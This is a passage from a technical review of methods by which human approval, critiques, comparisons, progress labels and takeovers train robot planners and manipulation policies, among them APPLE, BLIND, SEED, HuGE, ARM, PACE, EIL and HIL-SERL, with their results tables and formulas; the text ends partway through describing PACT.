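Wheeled robots usually navigate with a different kind of planner. One common type, the dynamic window approach (DWA), samples many combinations of forward and turning speed and predicts where each would take the robot. It then picks the combination that scores best on distance to obstacles, deviation from the route and progress towards the goal. Eight settings control its behaviour, including the top speed, the number of samples, the weight of each factor in the score and the margin around obstacles. A high top speed suits an open hall, but a narrow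 gap needs low speed and many samples. An expert normally chooses one compromise set of values for the whole building.

*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) leaves the planner in charge of driving and uses human feedback to choose the planner's settings. A person watches the robot and scores its performance as good or bad. A network learns to predict this score from the laser scan, the direction of the route and the settings in use. Like TAMER, APPLE maximises only the next predicted score.

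The discrete version chooses from a library of preset settings. If, in a narrow gap, the network predicts a 90% chance of approval for the careful settings and 20% for the fast ones, the robot uses the careful ones. The continuous version can choose any values within fixed ranges, such as a top speed between 0.2 and 2 metres per second. It trains a second network to output the settings with the highest predicted approval, with a bonus for varied choices so that it keeps exploring.

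APPLE belongs to a family of methods that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, bring together:

- APPLD learns from a demonstration. A person steers the robot through the course, and the program divides the drive into stretches. For each stretch, it searches for settings that would make the planner drive as the person did.
- APPLI learns in the same way from short takeovers where the robot got stuck or drove badly. Elsewhere it keeps the default settings.
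- APPLR learns in simulation from a programmed reward for speed, progress and avoiding obstacles.

APPLD and APPLI choose the planner's settings by comparing the robot's current surroundings with those where a person drove. APPLE instead chooses the settings it predicts the person will approve of, which may work better even when the current surroundings look similar to those where the person drove.

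Wang and colleagues first tested APPLE on simulated obstacle courses, 250 for training and 50 for testing. A formula replaced the person and scored the robot's speed in the direction of the route. Both versions of APPLE outperformed the default settings and APPLI. Three levels of feedback worked significantly better than two. Finer scales added little, except that the continuous version did much better with exact scores and also beat APPLR in 29% of the test courses.

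The formula gave 2.5 million scores, which would take a person 29 days without a break at one score per second. The formula also rewarded speed just before a narrow exit, where a person would want the robot to slow down, so human scores might be more useful.

Training on a physical robot took about 30 minutes, or at most 3,600 scores. One of the researchers followed the robot and pressed a button whenever it drove badly, and the program counted no press as approval. This saves the trainer effort, but the program also records approval whenever the trainer looks away. The table gives average times over five runs.

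| Obstacle course | Default settings | Takeovers (APPLI) | Approval (discrete APPLE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 143.1 s | 79.8 s | 75.2 s |
| New | 150.5 s | 86.4 s | 83.9 s |

Approval cut the time by almost half compared with the default settings. Its small lead over takeovers was not statistically significant. APPLE also chose from settings that APPLI had learned from takeovers. Wang and colleagues report that APPLE typically fails to learn without a reasonably good library of settings. The person giving approval doesn't need to steer, but somebody has to produce the settings first, by steering or by rough manual tuning.

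Approval had a clearer lead in another trial, but this may be due more to where people gave feedback than to which kind they gave. On the last of four courses, the robot took 76.4 seconds after learning from approval, 88.8 after learning from takeovers and 90.6 after learning from a demonstration. The person gave approval on that same course, while the takeovers came from the third course and the demonstration from the second. On each of these three courses, the method that used feedback from that course had the best average time.

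More human input can also make a robot slower. On one physical course, a robot that learned from four takeovers finished in 70.6 seconds, while one that also had demonstrations of the remaining stretches took 78.0 seconds. The person had driven too cautiously in places where the default settings already worked well. Learning from approval avoids this problem because the robot doesn't copy anyone's driving.

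### BLIND: changing the path

In *Human-Guided Motion Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Quintero-Peña, Chamzas and colleagues (2022) plan motions for a robot arm that can't sense every danger. In one task, the arm reaches into a box whose sides are mostly hidden from its camera. In the other, it carries an object from a dishwasher to a sink past a hot stove whose heat it can't sense. Their method, BLIND ("Bayesian Learning IN the Dark"), shows a person each motion before the robot makes it. The person accepts the motion or marks each segment as good or bad.

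The system must then infer a reward, or equivalently a cost, from these marks. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million possible poses, too many to learn about one by one. BLIND therefore runs an ordinary motion planner on several practice problems, cuts the resulting motions into waypoints and links them into a graph. The reward for a step in the graph is a weighted sum of features, such as the coordinates of the robot's hand.

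BLIND keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. It assumes that a segment is more likely to get a "good" mark if its Q-value is higher under the person's true reward. The probability of a whole set of marks is then:

P(marks | R) = ∏ pᵢ (good segments) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (bad segments)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a "good" mark for segment i under reward R. Suppose two rewards are equally likely at first. Under the first, moving over the stove is dangerous, and the chance of a "good" mark there is 10%. Under the second, it is harmless, and the chance is 80%. After one "bad" mark there, the probability of the first reward is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After a second, it is 95%.

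The system then finds the best path through the graph and passes the hand positions along it to a motion planner called Guided TrajOpt. This planner chooses joint positions q₀, q₁, …, q_T that minimise the total squared movement:

Σₜ ‖qₜ₊₁ − qₜ‖²

The motion must start and end in the right place, keep every part of the arm a safe distance from each visible obstacle, and pass through the chosen hand positions. The person sees the result, and the process repeats until they accept a motion or the limit is reached.

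Quintero-Peña and colleagues ran each method on 20 variations of both tasks, five times each. A problem counted as a failure if it needed more than 20 critiques.

| Method | Box: success | Box: motions shown | Stove: success | Stove: motions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND | 90% | 2.6 | 72% | 6.9 |
| Fixed penalty for bad segments | 84% | 4.2 | 60% | 9.3 |
| Earlier critique method, extended to a full arm | 70% | 6.9 | 55% | 12.2 |
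| Random weights after each critique | 43% | 15.2 | 21% | 18.9 |
| Motion planner without feedback | 46% | – | 22% | – |

Rejecting motions alone didn't help. With random weights, the robot succeeded no more often than a planner without feedback, even though it could show the person up to 20 motions. The fixed penalty gave most of the benefit, and BLIND's six-point lead over it on the box could be due to chance. BLIND more clearly reduced the number of motions the person had to look at.

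In these tests, a collision checker with a complete map gave the feedback instead of a person, so every mark was correct. A person might misjudge the gap between the robot's elbow and the side of the box. On the physical robot, one of the researchers gave the critiques, and no success rates were reported. The choice of features also limits what the robot can learn. A weighted sum of hand coordinates can favour a direction, such as higher or further left, but can't describe a hot spot that the hand may pass on either side.

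### What happens when the planner's model is wrong

The three systems keep different parts of the planner's guarantee, and it protects the robot only against dangers that the planner's model includes.

| | PACMAN | APPLE | BLIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| What feedback changes | The actions the planner may use | The planner's settings | The path for the robot's hand |
| What the planner still ensures | Each action meets its preconditions | Each movement passes the planner's obstacle check | The arm keeps its distance from visible obstacles |
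| The model misses a danger | Feedback makes the action rarer after the robot has tried it | The robot can learn to slow down nearby, but not to steer round it | The person can reject the motion before it happens |
| The model forbids something safe | Feedback can't add it | A smaller margin may open up a gap | Feedback can't add it |

PACMAN produces valid plans but doesn't guarantee finding one. If a trainer has punished a necessary action until its probability is 1%, the planner has to wait 100 time steps on average before that action becomes available, and it may reach its limit first. An ordinary symbolic planner would find the plan regardless of the trainer's feedback.

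Both papers on APPLE say that it inherits the planner's safety, but that safety depends on the settings that APPLE changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the default settings can lead to crashes in difficult places. One set in their library reduces the margin around obstacles from 30 centimetres to 1, which helps the robot through tight gaps but leaves almost no room for an error in the laser scan. An owner could limit this risk and keep APPLE's benefits by setting a minimum margin that feedback can't change.

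Of the three, only BLIND lets the person stop a mistake before the robot moves, which makes it the best suited to tasks involving hot stoves or breakable objects. But the planner doesn't protect against hidden obstacles, so if the person approves a bad motion, there is no other safeguard.

### Newer planners and corrections in words

These older results come from small problems: two grids, one small wheeled robot and two tasks for a robot arm. Nobody outside the research teams gave feedback in any of the trials. PACMAN, APPLE and BLIND also rely on actions, settings or features that someone chose in advance. Newer systems use language models to write or revise these, so a person's correction can add something the original description lacked.

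APPLE's most direct successor, *APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relies less on people. It trains a vision-language model to choose the planner's settings from a picture of the robot's surroundings and route. The training data come from an expert's hand-written rules and from APPLR, and a programmed reward then improves the model further. In tests with four navigation planners, it outperformed existing methods and generalised better to new courses. Because the planner handles the steering, the model doesn't have to respond at every control step. Human ratings add little here, since a program can measure speed and collisions. They are more useful for things people care about but have no formula for, such as how close a robot should come to someone who is eating.

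*OopsieRecover* (2026) takes an approach closer to BLIND's, but uses corrections to guide a pretrained policy. If a mug hits a coffee machine and a person steers it clear, the system represents the correction as a cost with three parts instead of just copying the movement. A gate determines when the correction applies, a correction term favours keeping clear of the machine, and a task term keeps the robot moving towards the tray. The cost refers to named objects instead of fixed coordinates, so it still applies if someone moves the machine.

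Language models can also write cost functions for a motion planner. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes two systems that do this, ReKep and VoxPoser. When an object moves, their motion planners can respond without calling the language model at every step. This matters for fast tasks, since slow computation charred the egg in the simulated apartment. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a judge comments on each failed motion, for example "too high, you missed the sponge". A language model then revises both the breakdown of the task and the motion. The robot tries again after the scene is reset, which would be harder if a drink had spilled.

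People can correct a whole plan in a similar way. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one system that lets people change the full task plan with spoken or written commands. In another, a person pushes the arm onto a better path, and a language model infers what the push means for future movements. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model planner that learns household preferences from instructions and from adjustments people make in daily life, sometimes without intending them as feedback. For example, an owner might carry a cup back from the sink.

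A language model that writes a plan itself can't guarantee that every step is possible. It can instead write the domain description and leave the planning to a symbolic planner. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests this approach with two kinds of automatic feedback instead of human feedback. One uses landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as "the robot is holding the cup". The other checks whether plans are valid. Both improved the descriptions, and the simple landmarks could work as well as the more detailed checks. The plan checks could fix a description that is too strict, because they would reject a plan that people know is possible. Someone with no programming experience could also supply a landmark.

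A false correction can do more harm when corrections are allowed to change more of the plan. In Taxi, the misleading passenger could not override the rule about pick-ups, but a language model might rewrite that rule if the passenger sounded confident. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes a safeguard called GAVA for robots that plan from text. The robot updates its beliefs at once from what it observes, but treats a person's correction as a hypothesis until its information confirms or contradicts the correction, or it goes to check. This works for facts, such as whether a cup is empty, because the robot can look inside. But if the owner says "I'm coming back for that", the robot has nothing to inspect and should leave the cup where it is.

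## How can human feedback guide tasks of many steps?

A robot arm cooks a hot dog in six steps: it picks up the skillet, puts it on the stove, picks up the sausage, puts it in the skillet, picks the sausage up again and puts it in the bun. These steps take about 600 small movements. If the sausage lands on the floor and a person says "bad", that feedback doesn't show which movement caused the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

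A yes-or-no verdict on a whole attempt carries at most one bit of information. Even with perfectly designed attempts, it would take ten verdicts to find one bad movement among 600, but only three to find one bad step among six. In practice it takes far more, because real attempts differ in many ways at once. Judging every movement would avoid the problem, but at one verdict per second the person would have to concentrate for ten minutes per hot dog. In the methods below, people judge something between a whole attempt and a single movement, such as one step or a few seconds of video.

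### Approving each skill

In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang et al., 2023), people judge the six steps. The system, SEED, gives the robot a library of ready-made skills: reach, pick, place, push and open the gripper. All but the last need parameters, mainly a position. Once the robot chooses "pick" and a position, an ordinary controller moves the arm there, typically in about 100 movements.

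One network chooses a skill and another chooses its parameters, such as where to grip. As in TAMER, a critic learns to predict the person's verdict on the choice, which is +1, 0 or −1. The first two networks then learn to favour choices with higher predicted verdicts, with a bonus for variety like APPLE's. Suppose the robot keeps proposing to grip the skillet 10 centimetres to the left of its handle. After several "bad" verdicts there and a "good" one at the handle, the critic predicts higher scores near the handle, and the proposals move towards it. The networks learn only from the predicted verdict on the next step, so the person has to think ahead and reject proposals involving the sausage until the skillet is on the stove.

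Before the arm moves, a camera image shows the person each choice, with the proposed grip position as a red dot and the gripper's orientation as a green bar. The robot carries out only the choices the person approves, so a key press can prevent a mistake such as a broken plate. However, the dot doesn't show whether the grip will hold. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) extends the idea to continuous movement. The operator sees the robot's planned motion overlaid on the real workspace and can take over before it goes wrong.

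In simulation, where a program gave the feedback, SEED learned to stack two blocks in 800,000 movements. MAPLE-aff, which uses the same kind of skills but learns from an environment reward and a hand-written bonus for sensible positions, needed about four million. Hiranaka and colleagues then trained a physical arm to sweep a toy into a dustpan, put a toy in a drawer and close it, and cook a hot dog. One person trained the robot twice on each task, and SEED learned all three.

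TAMER received the same number of verdicts and never completed a task. Each verdict judged one movement, however, and a skill took 100 movements, so TAMER's verdicts covered only about a hundredth as much activity. The comparison therefore shows that judging single movements requires many verdicts, but it doesn't show that the method can't work. Picking up the skillet is a better test of the feedback itself because SEED and MAPLE-aff both had ready-made skills. In 250 choices, SEED succeeded nine times on average and MAPLE-aff once.

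Hiranaka and colleagues also counted safety violations, meaning damage that required an emergency stop or a failure that required a manual reset. They divided these by the number of decisions, but a decision is one movement for TAMER and a whole skill for the other methods. To make the rates comparable, the table counts 100 movements as one skill.

| Violations per 100 skills | TAMER | MAPLE-aff | SEED |
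|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 25 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Putting a toy in a drawer | 26 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cooking a hot dog | 49 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

SEED's figures probably make it look somewhat better than it is, because the decisions counted seem to include proposals that the person rejected and the robot never carried out. Its rate per skill performed would be higher, although rejecting those proposals does improve safety.

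The trainer has to give feedback on every choice the robot makes until the robot is reliable. Coroiu and colleagues point out that each yes-or-no rating takes little effort but carries so little information that a robot needs more of them. The trainer's skill also matters. In SEED's physical tasks, the second training run went much better than the first, which Hiranaka and colleagues attribute to trainers learning to give better feedback.

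### Choosing where to explore

HuGE, short for "Human Guided Exploration", needs no library of skills and no constant supervision. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, show people two situations that the robot has already reached and ask which is nearer the goal. A network learns from the answers to estimate each situation's distance d from the goal, using the same Bradley-Terry model as the reward models above. The program then chooses a situation to explore from:

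P(s) = exp(−α d(s)) ÷ Σₛ′ exp(−α d(s′))

The sum covers all the situations reached so far, and α sets how strongly the program relies on the answers. If α is 1 and there are three situations with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the program picks the nearest 71% of the time and the furthest 4% of the time. The robot returns to the chosen situation as well as its current policy allows, then moves at random for a while and may reach a situation closer to the goal.

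The policy learns separately, from relabelled attempts. If the robot was aiming for the sink but left the cup beside the tap, the attempt is still a correct example of how to put a cup beside the tap. HuGE stores each action together with a situation the robot later reached, treats that situation as the goal, and trains the policy to imitate the action. To use the policy, someone gives it the real goal, for example as a picture.

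Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, with a program answering the questions. HuGE performed about as well as a version with perfect guidance. A method that trained a reward model on comparisons and maximised the model's score failed to complete several tasks, including a maze, though it often came close. Part of the difference in performance may come from that method's reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs more data than relabelling does.

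The researchers then recruited 109 acquaintances in 13 countries to guide a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in order. Thirty answers took under two minutes, so all 2,678 took about three hours in total. The robot learned better from these answers than from the program's answers or from 1,670 answers given by four people. Because the crowd gave more answers than the four people did, it isn't clear whether the crowd's variety helped.

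A small physical robot learned to move socks with about 130 answers and to draw the letter U with 150. One person gave the answers for each task, after five imperfect demonstrations. At the crowd's pace of about four seconds per answer, the answers for the sock task would have taken less than ten minutes, but the robot practised for 20 or 30 hours on the socks (the paper gives both figures) and for 6 hours on the drawing.

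### Do wrong answers only slow the robot down?

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong answers make exploration less efficient but don't corrupt the policy. This holds for the training data. If a crowd wrongly decides that a cup on the floor is nearly at the sink, the robot will put the cup there more often, but it will still correctly learn how to put a cup on the floor. A robot that maximised the crowd's score would instead leave the cup on the floor and never get it to the sink.

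They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the goal was 1.6 units from the start. They added random errors of about 1 unit to the distances that determined the answers. The network's estimates then had three peaks, only one at the goal, but the policy still learned to reach it. In another test, they stopped all feedback before the robot had found the last room. The robot still found it, but more slowly.

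But if a robot learns too slowly, it has in effect failed. In the example above, if the answers swap the nearest and furthest situations, the program explores from the nearest one 4% of the time instead of 71%, or about one-twentieth as often. If learning took twenty times as long, 20 hours of practice with the socks would become more than two weeks. The four-room test also used random errors, whereas a mistake that everyone shares, such as overlooking a wall in front of the goal, wouldn't average out.

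Relabelling also does not guarantee a good route. An attempt that wanders round the kitchen before reaching the sink is still a correct example of reaching it, so a policy that imitates the attempt may learn to wander. This made the drawing task especially hard. A stray line stays on the board, so only one exact sequence of movements produces the right picture, and the researchers had to make the robot explore in very small steps.

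### Learning without resets

Between attempts, a mechanism pulled the socks back into their corners, and a script erased the drawing board. Homes have no such mechanisms, and tidying up after every attempt is more work for a person than answering the questions. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), the robot continues from wherever the last attempt ended. It alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to the start, so it practises both the task and the reset.

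HuGE often gets stuck under these conditions because the robot can't always get from its current position to the situation people consider nearest the goal. The follow-up system, GEAR, therefore also estimates how often the robot has gone from situations like the current one to each candidate situation, and discards a candidate when the estimate is too low. It chooses among the rest by their estimated distance from the goal. If none remain, the robot explores at random.

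A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room full of obstacles in 8 hours, with 453 answers from 40 online workers. An arm learned to push a bowl across a table in one hour, with 200 answers from 22 workers. Both robots started from about ten demonstrations. At 50 cents per dozen questions, the 453 answers would cost about $20, not counting questions that check whether workers understand the task. In a simulated trial, Balsells and colleagues rejected 12 of 78 workers, partly using such checks, so their crowd was less noisy than an unscreened one.

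The arm still needed help about once every 30 minutes, when the bowl got stuck in a corner and someone had to nudge it free. Balsells and colleagues also warn that this kind of exploration can be unsafe, since a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling a drink.

### What the two methods assume

| | SEED | HuGE and GEAR |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must supply | Reliable skills and a way to locate objects | A goal that a picture or a set of positions can show |
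| What the person judges | The robot's next choice | Which of two past situations is nearer the goal |
| When the person is needed | At every choice during training | Occasionally, from anywhere |
| Effect of a wrong answer | The robot learns the wrong choice | The robot explores in the wrong place |
| How the robot explores | By proposing choices for approval | By moving at random from promising situations |

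SEED suits a kitchen with glasses and hot pans if its library includes the skills the job needs. It can't learn to plug in a charger if it can only choose between picking and pushing. HuGE can discover new movements, but it suits soft or sturdy objects and needs progress to be visible. Two pictures of a plug touching a socket may look equally close to success even if one plug is jammed.

Some newer work relaxes these assumptions. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses feedback to learn the skills themselves. In one test, researchers who knew the task gave 400 judgements in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills closely matched those learned from feedback generated by a program. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) has people pick out the 3 to 15 seconds where a robot usually fails, then applies reinforcement learning to that part separately.

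Better intermediate goals can also help a robot that already moves fairly well. *PILOT* (2026) describes a planner that generates pictures of the next few subgoals and searches for movements that reach them. On ten long simulated tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with its own subgoals and 88% of the time with frames from an expert's recording instead. Nobody chose those frames by hand, but the gap suggests how much good human guidance could add.

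### Marking progress within an attempt

The strongest recent results come from having people label recordings afterward. *SARM* (2025) argues that preferences between whole attempts work for simple tasks with one objective but struggle when a task has several stages. Its reward model learns from recordings in which people have marked the stages. This approach gives the robot credit for finishing a stage but handles setbacks badly. For example, if a half-folded towel falls open, the robot loses progress on the task while the recording continues.

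*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler labels, which mark whether the robot made progress (+1), lost ground (−1) or did neither (0) in each short stretch of a recording. A model learns to give these labels itself and adds them up into a progress curve. The policy then imitates the recordings, with each stretch weighted by how much progress the robot made in it. The weight is 0.5 for average progress, rising to 1 for stretches at least two standard deviations above average and falling to 0 for those at least two below.

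In the eight-stage test, a two-armed robot had two minutes to pull one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box. Every policy learned from the same 20 hours of recordings.

| How the policy used the recordings | Success | Towels per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated everything equally | 62.1% | 18 |
| SARM's stage labels and weights | 78.5% | 24 |
| Progress labels with SARM's weights | 92.3% | – |
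| Progress labels with ARM's weights | 99.4% | 32 |

About two-thirds of the improvement over SARM came from the labels and the rest from the new weights. The labels were also quicker to make, with a person labelling 250 samples for progress in an eight-hour shift but only 100 for stages. These results come from one task, but it's the kind that gave robots trouble in the folding trials described earlier.

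Labels of this kind can also improve the critic's estimates. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, train a critic to predict how many steps remain, with an added penalty if the attempt will fail. Ignoring discounting, the credit for a stretch of movement is:

credit = predicted steps before − (steps taken + predicted steps after)

If the critic predicts 100 remaining steps and then, after the robot takes 10, predicts 85, the credit for those 10 steps is 100 − (10 + 85) = +5. If the second prediction is 95 instead, the credit is −5. But a single image can mislead the critic, because a gripper beside a mug looks much the same just before it picks the mug up and just after it puts the mug down. Song and colleagues therefore have people mark where each phase of the task begins and ends, and they train the critic to recognise the phases from short sequences of images.

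On three physical tasks (wiping a table, folding a towel, and placing a mug and turning a knob), PACE succeeded in 81.8% of attempts. ReCAP, an earlier method that learns from the outcomes of whole attempts without marked phases, succeeded in 66.5%. Each figure comes from 450 attempts. Successful attempts also took an average of 59 seconds instead of 76.

The phase marks explain only part of the gain, because PACE also changes how the policy uses the credit. The policy first learns only from good stretches, then from both good and bad ones. When Song and colleagues ran the last round of physical training with the same credit but only the good stretches, success reached just 67.8%. The marks apply to one task at a time, and people have to review failed attempts by hand when it isn't clear how far the robot got.

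Models can do some of this sorting. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), one model detects when the robot is in trouble, a ready-made skill attempts a repair, and a judge accepts or rejects the result. The policy then imitates only the accepted repairs, not the mistakes that led to them. The judge is the weak point because models still misjudge contact.

### When the right order isn't visible

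A salad looks the same whether or not the robot washed its gripper after handling raw chicken, so a person comparing two pictures for HuGE can't tell the difference. The robot may then learn to skip washing because that takes fewer steps. SEED's trainer would remember the chicken and reject "pick up the lettuce", but the network can learn this rule only if the state records what the robot has touched. For the hot dog task, Hiranaka and colleagues added a similar record to the state themselves, using markers for completed steps.

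*RoboLongR* (2026) addresses this with a reward model that takes the robot's history into account. Such a model learns little about broken rules from demonstrations alone, because people rarely break rules when demonstrating a task. The system therefore uses the final outcome of each attempt to find failures that the reward model keeps scoring highly, then corrects the model. This works for rules that affect the outcome, but it would miss the unwashed gripper unless someone fell ill.

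Unstated preferences are even harder to handle. Suppose one host wants plates cleared as soon as they are empty, while another wants them left until every guest has finished. If both answer HuGE's questions, their answers about a half-cleared table cancel out, and the robot explores without guidance on when to clear the plates. With SEED, the second host can reject "pick up the plate" before the robot does it, but unless the state shows whether guests are still eating, SEED has the same problem with plates as PACMAN has with cups.

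A person can supply the missing condition in a sentence. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), 20 people watched a simulated robot and commented on individual subtasks in their own words, interrupting it whenever they liked. The system stored each comment with the action, objects and scene it applied to, for use in new tasks. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the system asks for a comment only when an automatic check finds that a subgoal has failed, and writes the correction into the skill. This check would miss the second host's complaint, because the robot has cleared the plate successfully. The host would have to speak up unprompted, and the robot would still need to recognise when the last guest has finished.

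## What does a robot learn when a person takes over the controls?

When a robot tilts a half-full cup, its owner can say "bad" or take the controls and level the cup. The robot can learn from the takeover both that it was about to do badly and what to do instead.

Methods that learn from takeovers differ mainly in how much they rely on the person's actions being good. They range from having the robot copy whatever the person did to treating the person's movements as data and using a reward to evaluate them.

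### Learning from the times nobody steps in

A supervisor who leaves the controls alone is also giving feedback. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that a person has a standard of "good enough", leaves the robot alone while it meets that standard and takes over as soon as it doesn't. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a). Here a low score is good, and the robot picks the action with the lowest one. Each attempt puts three kinds of constraint on the scores:

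- Q(s, a) ≤ 0 for the robot's movements well before the takeover, which were good enough;
- Q(s, a) > 0 for its movements just before the takeover, which were bad;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the person's action a during the takeover and every other action a′.

The training loss is the total amount by which the scores break these constraints. Suppose the robot carries the cup for ten seconds before the owner steps in, and the program counts the last two seconds as bad. A movement from the first eight seconds with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, so training lowers its score. A movement from the last two seconds with a score of −0.4 adds 0.4, so training raises it. If the owner's action, levelling the cup, scores 0.5 and tilting it further scores 0.2, that adds 0.3, and training moves the two scores until the owner's action no longer has the worse score.

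An earlier method, HG-DAgger, copies only what the person does during takeovers. Spencer and colleagues argue that this teaches a robot to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. A car trained this way would learn to steer back from the edge of the track, but not to stay near the middle. With EIL, a car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of steering.

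EIL works less well when the person is slow or distracted. If the owner looks away while the robot tilts the cup, the program records approval, as APPLE's does when nobody presses the button. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer version of the study, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what makes a person step in, and that corrections to a robot arm may be far from optimal. EIL also gives the robot no signal to improve further once it performs well enough that the person doesn't step in.

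### HIL-SERL: letting a reward judge the takeover

A robot needs a reward to improve on its teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine one with takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL, which the journal Science Robotics later published. Training for each task goes like this:

1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. It gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The only other reward is a small penalty for using the gripper, in tasks that involve grasping.
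2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a replay buffer for human data.
3. The robot practises while the person watches. The person can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and turns in every direction.
4. The program stores the robot's own movements in a separate buffer and the person's takeovers in both.
5. A learning process trains on batches drawn half from each buffer and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.

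Drawing equally from the two buffers makes half of the training samples human data, even when the human buffer is much smaller. If the human buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, each step in the human buffer is drawn ten times as often as each step in the other.

The learning process reduces two losses, one for the critic and one for the actor:

critic loss = [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′))]²

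actor loss = −[Q(s, a) + αH]

Here a high Q is good again. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, used to keep the critic's target steady, and a′ is the action the current policy would take next. In the actor loss, a is the action the policy chooses, H measures how varied its choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts. Both losses are averaged over the batch.

Neither loss rewards the robot for agreeing with the person. If a takeover leads to success, the critic's estimate for those movements rises and the policy shifts towards them. If the robot later finds better movements, the policy shifts to those instead. Discounting also favours faster success. With a discount factor of 0.98, success after 50 steps is worth 0.36 at the start, while success after 100 steps is worth only 0.13. A robot trained to copy a slow person gets no such reward for speeding up.

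Luo and colleagues advise making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. If the person keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, the critic overrates the situations that led there, which can make training unstable. People stepped in often at first, then less often until the robot needed no help. Luo told Tech Briefs that the robot needed close supervision for roughly the first 30% of training.

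The table shows some of the results, each from 100 attempts. The baseline for most tasks is HG-DAgger, trained on the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. The baseline for the last two tasks is a policy trained to copy 50 or 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Training | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
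| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
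| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train. These are remarkable results for tasks that require contact and precision; GPT-6 Astra failed all eleven of its attempts with the plug. Even so, a robot that fails 3% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. At the average of 5.4 seconds per attempt, it would fail about 20 times an hour.

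Luo and colleagues tested how much the takeovers contributed by removing them on three tasks and giving the robot 200 demonstrations instead of about 20. Success fell to 48% with the memory card and to zero with the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot failed at all three. The Jenga robot also learned without takeovers, because a person can't correct a whip stroke once it has started. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most in slow, precise work, where a person has time to see a mistake coming.

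Demonstrations show a good path to the slot but not what to do a few millimetres to one side of it. As training went on, the positions the robot visited with the memory card narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot, and the critic became most sensitive to small changes in action inside the funnel. With HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more spread out.

### What "superhuman" refers to

Luo and colleagues call the robot's speed superhuman, but they report no times for people. They compared HIL-SERL with policies that imitate people steering the robot with a SpaceMouse. Because those policies copy the teleoperator's movements, HIL-SERL is probably also faster than the teleoperator, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is faster than a person working by hand. The only result for someone working by hand is anecdotal. Luo told Tech Briefs that he had tried the Jenga task himself with a whip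 and never succeeded.

### When the person steps in late or steers badly

People react late, hesitate and sometimes steer the wrong way. HIL-SERL should cope with this better than pure imitation, because bad corrections earn no reward. But other teams have had less success with it. In the *OHP-RL* tests, HIL-SERL succeeded 98% of the time at pressing a bell but only 16% at moving a sandbag. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) measured a 0% success rate on a task of threading a cable round a post and plugging it in.

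Both teams were testing their own improvements. Iavorskaia and colleagues also stopped cable training after 45 minutes, while the timing belt had needed six hours, so part of the gap may come from shorter training. Several studies from 2026 attribute another part to how HIL-SERL uses takeovers.

A successful rescue can make the mistake before it look good. Suppose the robot drifts away from the slot, the person steps in, and the card goes in 30 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, that success is worth 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 at the takeover. In principle, the critic should credit the drift only with what the robot's own next action would have achieved, but until its estimates distinguish that action from the person's, it credits the drift with the rescue.

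*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* proposes a method called PACT that takes this credit back:

1. A progress model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1.
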